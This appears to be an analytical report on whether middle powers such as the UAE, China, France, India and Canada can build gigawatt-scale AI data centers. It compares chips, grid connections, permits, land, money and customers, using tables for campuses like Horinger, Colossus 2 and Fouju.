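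### The argument over hosting chips in the Gulf

The economic case is that the Gulf can build power plants faster than the United States. Tim Fist, co-author of a report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made this argument to the newsletter Transformer in late 2024, citing the region's experienced builders, natural resources and lighter permitting. The report predicted that data centers worldwide would need another 130 GW by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only 30 GW.

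The American power shortage has been less severe than expected so far. Developers bypassed the grid by generating power from gas on site, and the first 200 MW took about as long in Abilene as in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf's speed is therefore a reason for American companies to build there as well, but it doesn't prove that they have to.

Supporters of conditional exports also argue on diplomatic grounds that a country that depends on American chips has a reason to accept American security rules, while a ban could push it toward China. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the export approvals as a core part of "Compute Diplomacy" under Trump. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, which benefits directly from the UAE's new export status, argues that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen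 AI security*).

Critics worry most about theft and access. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer that a model's weights, or parameters, would be significantly harder to protect abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, added that American intelligence agencies would have more trouble investigating and preventing theft there. He also warned that a host country could rent computing to Chinese customers or train models for them without moving any chips.

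ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* supports Pilz's point about renting. It finds that much of China's computing power comes from chips its companies use remotely through the cloud. Counting chips in Abu Dhabi would not reveal who was using them, so inspectors would also need to check G42's customers.

Other objections are political. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the July rule because, she said, the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX also used the company's digital currency to make a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Even if the rule was sound on security grounds, its link to one president's family makes it easier for the next administration to attack.

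The United States and the UAE depend on each other. Pilz argued that the United States loses influence over how AI is used when more of the computing is abroad, because the host country sets the rules on safety and copyright. But the UAE faces the larger risk, since American officials can stop the supply of new chips to a campus that cost $38 billion.

### China as a test

China has most of what a middle power could offer, on a much larger scale. Under its Eastern Data, Western Computing plan, the government directs data centers to inland regions with land and cheap energy. Hanso (2025) examines the plan in *More Than Meets the AI*. The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) reports that companies have built dozens of data centers in the southwestern province of Guizhou in recent years.

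The result is many sites but not much computing capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official national total of 788 exaflops (788 billion billion calculations a second) in June 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s, fewer than Epoch AI now estimates for Colossus 2 alone.

Huawei's Horinger data center campus is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI using satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They excluded the northern zone, where the buildings have too little cooling for powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Blurred fan blades and water vapor over a cooling tower suggested that three of the four were running.

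Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, assuming four months between sale and use. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI counts 170 MW as in use, rather than 286 MW, because one building had yet to open and about a quarter of the rack space is probably empty.

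The first cluster at Colossus 2 had almost the same number of chips. Its computing power in the table assumes 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip.

| | Horinger, three buildings | Colossus 2, first cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 113,000 | 110,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 239 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 275,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,150 |

A gigawatt of Huawei's chips would therefore do roughly the same work as 410 MW of Nvidia's. Cheap power can partly make up for this, but Huawei also has too few chips. It had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and a gigawatt campus with as many chips per megawatt as Horinger would have needed nearly three-quarters of them. Even all 907,000 together would have had only about 60% of the computing power that Colossus 2 had at the time of the study. Colossus 2 then had 14 times as much computing power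 as Horinger.

State direction didn't make Horinger quick to build, either. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the campus took 34 months to reach 170 MW, while Abilene passed a gigawatt of facility power in 29 months. A shortage of chips may have slowed the later buildings, since there was little reason to finish them before Huawei could supply the chips.

Larger Chinese sites are on the way. In August, the energy company Envision finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). The claim may refer to the size of one building, because Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger in computing power. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek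 plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips there. Epoch AI's projections for the same chip at Horinger imply that DeepSeek's chips would draw about 280 MW and match the computing power of roughly 78,000 H100s, about the same as Horinger today.

The shortage is unlikely to end soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also finds that the best American chips are pulling further ahead of the best Chinese ones, from about five times their performance to seventeen times by 2027.

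China is an imperfect test, because part of the chip shortage is Beijing's choice. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that regulators bar Chinese customers from using Nvidia's H200, an older chip, outside China. But Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A company that followed both instructions couldn't use an H200 anywhere. Even with unlimited H200s, though, Chinese campuses would have older chips than American campuses.

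### Can a middle power manage without Washington?

No middle power can fill a gigawatt campus with advanced chips if the US government objects. China has far more money and engineers and hasn't managed it, and Huawei can't meet demand in China, let alone supply a large campus abroad. The UAE could provide land, power and money by itself, but these were of little use until the US approved the chip exports.

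Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India don't need a bargain like the UAE's as long as BIS leaves its worldwide requirement unenforced. Their own backing could be enough to prepare a site, and they can invite American customers without giving up trade with China or paying for data centers in Texas. But they would still depend on Washington after the campus opened. If its 460,000 processors lasted four years, the owner would have to import about 115,000 new ones a year, under whatever rules Washington had by then.

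## How close are France, India and Canada?

None of the three is likely to have a gigawatt campus running before about 2030. France is closest, with a permitted site outside Paris, a grid contract and a customer for the first phase. In India, Google is both customer and investor, but its project depends on new transmission lines and on land in three separate places. Canada has cheap gas and empty industrial land, but its best-known proposal launched without a customer. Chips aren't the obstacle, because all three countries can currently import Nvidia's without an American license.

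### France has the power but a long queue

France exported a record 92 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported in 2025, according to RTE (2026), which operates the French transmission grid. A campus drawing a full gigawatt all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, so the surplus equals the annual use of about ten such campuses. The surplus shrinks on cold evenings, when electric heating pushes up demand. RTE also reports that data centers connected directly to the transmission grid used almost 1 terawatt-hour in 2025, or a little over 100 MW on average.

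Developers have reserved far more than that. Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), citing an analysis by the French think tank the Shift Project, puts data center reservations at 5 GW at the end of 2024 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026. French companies hold only 9% of the total. Enerdata's *RTE reports annual 2025 balance* gives a figure of 14 GW for the end of 2025, consistent with that growth.

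Many of these projects will wait years to connect to the grid. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026) reports that a connection can take nine years in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, longer than it takes to get permits and build the data center. The region's planning agency also points to phantom projects that can clog the queue, a problem Texas and Britain share.

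The wait can be long outside Paris too. Google asked about connecting a 1.2 GW data center near Châteauroux in central France, and RTE proposed a connection that would cost €67 million and take seven to eight years, according to InternetUA's *Google планує побудувати у Франції ще один дата-центр потужністю 1,2 ГВт* (2026). That price is about 0.2% of the cost of a gigawatt campus. Google would presumably pay many times more for an earlier date, but RTE's standard procedure offers no way to buy one. Google says it has made no final decision on any French site.

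France created a fast track for a few large electricity users in May 2025. It connects them directly to the 400-kilovolt lines that form the backbone of the grid, according to a statement from the energy regulator, CRE, *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie approuve la procédure de raccordement* (2025). The first contract went to a campus at Fouju, a village southeast of Paris.

### Fouju and Abu Dhabi

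MGX of Abu Dhabi is an investor in both the Fouju campus and the one in Abu Dhabi. MGX, Nvidia, Mistral AI and the French public investment bank Bpifrance each own part of Campus IA, the French developer. France and the UAE agreed on an AI partnership in February 2025, and the French project was presented at a summit on 19 May, four days after the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled.

Under the contract that RTE (2026) announced in January, Fouju will have 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029. The equipment will eventually allow for 1,400 MW, but the contract sets no date. The regional environmental authority expects the finished campus to consume about 850 MW, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. That is 61% of the 1,400 MW maximum, within Epoch AI's usual range for average consumption, so the two figures are compatible.

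Land was easy to find. Fouju had a business park of about 70 hectares next to two 400-kilovolt lines, according to France's national commission for public debate (CNDP, 2026). At full size, the site would have more than seven times the power capacity per square kilometer of the original Abilene campus, and it doesn't need room for a power plant.

Permits took longer. The local group of municipalities lists the main steps in Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026):

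| Date | Step at Fouju |
|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | Public consultation |
| January 2026 | Grid contract |
| April–May 2026 | Public inquiry |
| July 2026 | New zoning and environmental permits |
| August 2026 | Building permit for the first phase |
| September 2026 | Planned start of construction |
| Early 2028 | First three data centers due to open |

The building permit came 15 months after the summit. That is quick for France, where an AI data center takes two and a half years to authorize, according to the head of the telecoms group Iliad (Lellouche, 2026, *« Deux ans et demi pour autoriser un data center IA en France »*). But in Abu Dhabi, Khazna started clearing land less than a month after the announcement.

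This head start accounts for nearly all the difference between the two projects. Fouju's developer has allowed about 17 months from building permit to opening, and Khazna took about 18 months from clearing the land to finishing its first 200 MW. If both schedules hold, the French phase will open more than a year after the Emirati buildings were finished. At the Carnegie rate, delaying 200 MW by a year costs about $1.1 billion.

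Nobody has confirmed that construction at Fouju began in September. The municipal calendar lists that start date, but under a heading that dates the work to 2027–2028, and archaeologists were due to excavate 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026. But Campus IA has hired the French builder Eiffage for more than €120 million to supply shared infrastructure and a substation for the full 1.4 GW, according to Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026). Like Lancium in Texas, the developer is preparing for far more power than its first customer needs.

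Environmental groups are trying to stop the project in court. Compare the Cloud's *French NGOs move to block €30bn data centre* describes objections to the 613 planned backup generators, the heat, and leaks of persistent pollutants from cooling fluids. Atlantico's October 2026 opinion piece *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* describes the appeals as blocking the campus. Under French law, an appeal doesn't normally suspend a permit unless a judge orders it, but lenders often prefer to wait for the outcome, so a delay looks more likely than a cancellation.

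### Fluidstack's departure

The other large French project of February 2025 has to start over. Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, signed a memorandum with the French government for a supercomputer whose €10 billion first phase would operate in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. The plan became a one-gigawatt campus at Bosquel, in northern France. In March 2026 Fluidstack withdrew from the campus and from a second project south of Paris linked to Mistral.

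Fluidstack abandoned its $11 billion French data centre projects to concentrate on the United States after winning larger contracts there, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). It will rent the buildings for Anthropic's $50 billion American programme. Because Fluidstack left for American customers, a faster grid connection might not have kept it in France.

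Bosquel found a replacement within three months. On 30 May, SoftBank Group (2026) announced that a joint venture of SoftBank and the French company Sesterce had won the right to develop the gigawatt site, but it named no customer or opening date. The project is part of SoftBank's commitment to build 5 GW in France for up to €75 billion (SoftBank Group, 2026). The first €45 billion would pay for 3.1 GW in the north of the country by 2031, according to TelecomTV's *SoftBank Group to build 5 GW of AI datacentre capacity in France*.

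That first phase costs €14.5 billion, or about $17 billion, per gigawatt. Epoch AI currently puts the full price at about $38 billion per gigawatt, with roughly $26 billion for computing hardware and $12 billion for everything else. SoftBank's budget is therefore probably for land, buildings and power equipment, and someone else would have to supply the chips. Fouju's reported €50 billion for 1.4 GW is about $41 billion per gigawatt, which is enough to cover the chips as well.

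Since May, EDF, the state-owned electricity company, has chosen SoftBank as preferred bidder for a 400 MW data center at a former power plant in Bouchain. In November SoftBank got fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project, according to a one-line item from 东方财富网, *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026). If RTE keeps to the pace it promised at Fouju, 23 months from contract to first power, the 1.3 GW project could have electricity in late 2028 or 2029.

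Pledges to France at the 2026 summit came to more than €110 billion for about 10 GW, though officials and investors warned about the grid and approvals (Chang, 2026, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*). The site closest to opening, the cloud company Nebius's data center in Béthune, is much smaller. Nebius plans to open it at the end of 2026 and to invest a total of €8 billion there (Mestayer, 2026, *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d'euros pour son data center*). At Epoch AI's price, that would buy about 240 MW.

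### Who would use a French gigawatt?

France lacks a customer for most of the capacity. Mistral has reserved up to 200 MW at Fouju. That would fill the first phase, where 240 MW of facility power leaves 170 to 200 MW for computing. The remaining 1,160 MW in the grid plan has no announced user.

Mistral is unlikely to fill it alone. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the company borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to chips, they need about 30 MW. In September, Mistral raised €3 billion, less than half the cost of 200 MW of capacity, including chips.

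Microsoft decided in July to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal is the best evidence that a bigger customer will come, and lenders would rather rely on Microsoft than on a three-year-old startup. But a few billion dollars would pay for only a few hundred megawatts over several years, so Fouju probably needs another contract or two of that size before anyone builds the second phase.

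### India has Google but needs lines and land

In October 2025 Google announced that it would spend $15 billion by 2030 on a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the southeastern state of Andhra Pradesh. Its partners are the telecoms company Airtel and AdaniConneX, a data center venture of the Adani Group. Google supplies the demand, the chips and much of the money, so the project doesn't need to find an anchor tenant. As with SoftBank's plan, $15 billion would roughly cover a gigawatt of buildings and power equipment but not the computing hardware, so the eventual total should be much higher.

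Visakhapatnam may get a gigawatt of data center capacity spread across several sites rather than on one campus. The state planned to provide about 480 acres in three places, Tarluvada, Adavivaram and Rambilli. The northernmost is roughly 60 km from the southernmost, which is too far for Epoch AI to count them as one data center. Google is used to training models across linked sites, so the split matters less to it than to most companies.

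The split probably reflects how hard it is to assemble land in India, where farms are small. Some of the land at Tarluvada is "assigned" land, which the state once gave to poor families and which they can't freely sell. To take it back, officials have to settle with each of the many holders, and some farmers objected to the terms in 2025. The state has also offered incentives, including cheaper land and electricity, that Indian newspapers valued at about 220 billion rupees ($2.5 billion).

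India's national grid is large enough for a gigawatt campus, which would add 0.4% to a peak demand of about 250 GW. Two coal plants near Visakhapatnam have a combined capacity of about 3 GW. But Google wants clean electricity, most of which would come from solar and wind farms in less populated areas, and India has been slow to connect them. In the year to March 2025, the country completed about 8,800 circuit-kilometers of transmission lines, 42% short of its target. A line may cross hundreds of landholdings, and each owner can dispute the compensation for a tower. Solar farms in Rajasthan have had to cut their output because the lines to carry it weren't ready.

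The second large project avoids some of these problems. Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, is building data centers at Jamnagar in the western state of Gujarat, where it already owns a huge refinery complex. Early reports in January 2025 described a 3 GW site. Reliance is developing solar farms in nearby Kutch, so one company could control the land, the power and the buildings. Reliance would still need transmission lines between Kutch and Jamnagar.

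In February 2026 Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, announced plans to spend 10 trillion rupees (about $110 billion) over seven years on AI and related infrastructure, and said that more than 120 MW at Jamnagar would start up in the second half of 2026. The full sum would buy nearly 3 GW of AI data centers at Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt. Reliance can fill part of a campus with its own telecoms and AI businesses, and Google agreed in 2025 to set up a cloud region at Jamnagar, but neither is known to need as much as a gigawatt.

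India lacks power that arrives on time. The shortfall in new power lines is the strongest evidence against an early opening, and Colt's experience in Mumbai also suggests delay. But Google has good reason to keep pressing for power, because without it the company would be paying for buildings it can't use. Early reports of the Visakhapatnam plan gave 2028 for the first phase. A partial opening around then is plausible, but a full gigawatt before 2030 would require India to build lines much faster than it has.

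### Wonder Valley and Alberta's grid

Canada's largest proposal is Wonder Valley, which the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary announced in December 2024. It would be built on industrial land in the Municipal District of Greenview, in northwestern Alberta, and grow to 7.5 GW, powered by its own gas plants. Gas supply is the strongest part of the plan. At the rate in Energy Transfer's contract, the 1.4 GW first phase would need about 280 million cubic feet a day. That is under 3% of Alberta's production, and gas there usually costs less than at Henry Hub.

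The published costs are harder to believe. O'Leary's company put the whole project at C$70 billion, which is less than $7 billion per gigawatt in US dollars. That is little more than half of what Epoch AI estimates for buildings and power equipment, excluding chips. The company put the first phase at about C$2.8 billion, or about $1.4 billion per gigawatt, while Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an on-site power plant alone costs $5 billion.

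Opposition from neighbors could also delay Wonder Valley. In January 2025 the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation publicly objected that it had not been properly consulted and raised concerns about water. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples when a decision may affect their rights, so a court can overturn a permit if the consultation was poor.

A campus on Alberta's grid would face tighter limits. By June 2025, developers had asked to connect more than 16 GW of large loads, mostly data centers, to a grid with a record peak of about 12.4 GW. The grid operator, AESO, responded by capping these connections at a combined 1,200 MW until 2028. Pembina and Kineticor's gas plant and data center project near Edmonton, called Greenlight, received 907 MW. A project at the power company TransAlta's Keephills site received 230 MW, which left too little under the cap for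 another gigawatt project.

Alberta then gave developers more reason to supply their own power. A law from late 2025 favors data centers that do so. The province also planned to charge grid-connected data centers of 75 MW or more a levy of 2% of the value of their computer hardware. The levy would come to about $500 million for a gigawatt data center, though owners could deduct it from provincial income tax. Wonder Valley would avoid both the cap and the levy if it stayed off the grid, but it would have to join the worldwide queue for turbines or buy several hundred engines.

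Greenlight therefore looks more likely than Wonder Valley to become Canada's first campus near a gigawatt. It has a grid allocation, and Pembina already transports gas commercially. Its developers have aimed for around 2030.

Canadian provinces with plentiful hydropower ration it. Quebec's government chooses which large users get new power, and British Columbia decided in 2025 to offer AI data centers 300 MW every two years. At that rate, one company would need about seven years to collect a gigawatt in British Columbia, even if it won every allocation.

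### Ottawa's smaller ambitions

The Canadian government aims to build computing capacity under Canadian control, but on a scale far below a gigawatt. Its C$2 billion program of 2024 would pay for about 40 MW of data center capacity, including chips. Up to C$240 million of that was for Cohere, the country's best-known AI developer, enough for roughly 5 MW. The 2025 budget added about C$926 million for public AI computing over five years, and in early 2026 the government invited proposals for Canadian-controlled data centers of more than 100 MW.

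An agreement between Ottawa and Alberta in November 2025 set a more ambitious goal of thousands of megawatts of AI computing in the province, a large portion of it for Canada and its allies. It doesn't commit either government to rent that capacity. Domestic control may also put off the companies that could rent it, since nearly all of them are American.

Canada lacks a customer for a gigawatt-scale campus. American companies do invest there. Microsoft said in December 2025 that it would spend C$19 billion there between 2023 and 2027, but that money is spread across many sites. The same companies can get cheap gas in Texas, where approvals can take weeks and more electricians and suppliers already work on such projects. Alberta's chances are best if American sites get harder to build, either because the US grid runs out of spare capacity around 2028, as SemiAnalysis expects, or because more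 communities refuse them.

Australia is in a similar position. It has land, sunshine and an OpenAI agreement for a planned 550 MW campus in Sydney, but nothing close to a gigawatt in operation.

### The projects side by side

The entries for India and Canada rely mainly on what the companies and governments have announced.

| | Fouju, France | Visakhapatnam, India | Jamnagar, India | Wonder Valley, Canada |
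|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes, 70 hectares | About 480 acres in three places; some farmers objected | Reliance's own complex | Industrial land in Greenview |
| Permits | First phase approved, under appeal | State approved the investment | State supports the project | Provincial regulator must approve the power plant |
| Grid connection | Contract for 240 MW, then 700 MW | Needs new lines | Needs lines from Kutch | None planned |
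| Generation | National nuclear surplus | Coal nearby; clean power further away | Own solar farms, in development | Own gas plants, not built |
| Money | MGX, Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral | Google and partners | Reliance | Not secured at launch |
| Anchor tenant | Mistral, up to 200 MW | Google | Reliance itself, partly Google | None at launch |
| Chips | No US license needed | No US license needed | No US license needed | No US license needed |
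| Megawatts running | None | None known | 120 MW promised, not confirmed | None |
| Next date | Early 2028 | 2028, by early reports | Second half of 2026 | No firm date |

The Carnegie model ranks Canada and India among its top five countries and France lower, but France has the most advanced of these projects on paper. Its grid operator has signed agreements to provide specific amounts of power by specific dates. None of the other three projects is known to have such an agreement.

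By the time these sites open, a gigawatt will be a modest size. When Fouju's first phase starts in early 2028, with at most 200 MW for computing, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be approaching 2,263 MW, more than eleven times as much. Fouju's second phase would bring it to between 500 and 580 MW at the end of 2029. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 16 GW by the same date, well beyond any campus now proposed. At half that pace, it would reach about 4.5 GW, roughly eight times the size of Fouju.
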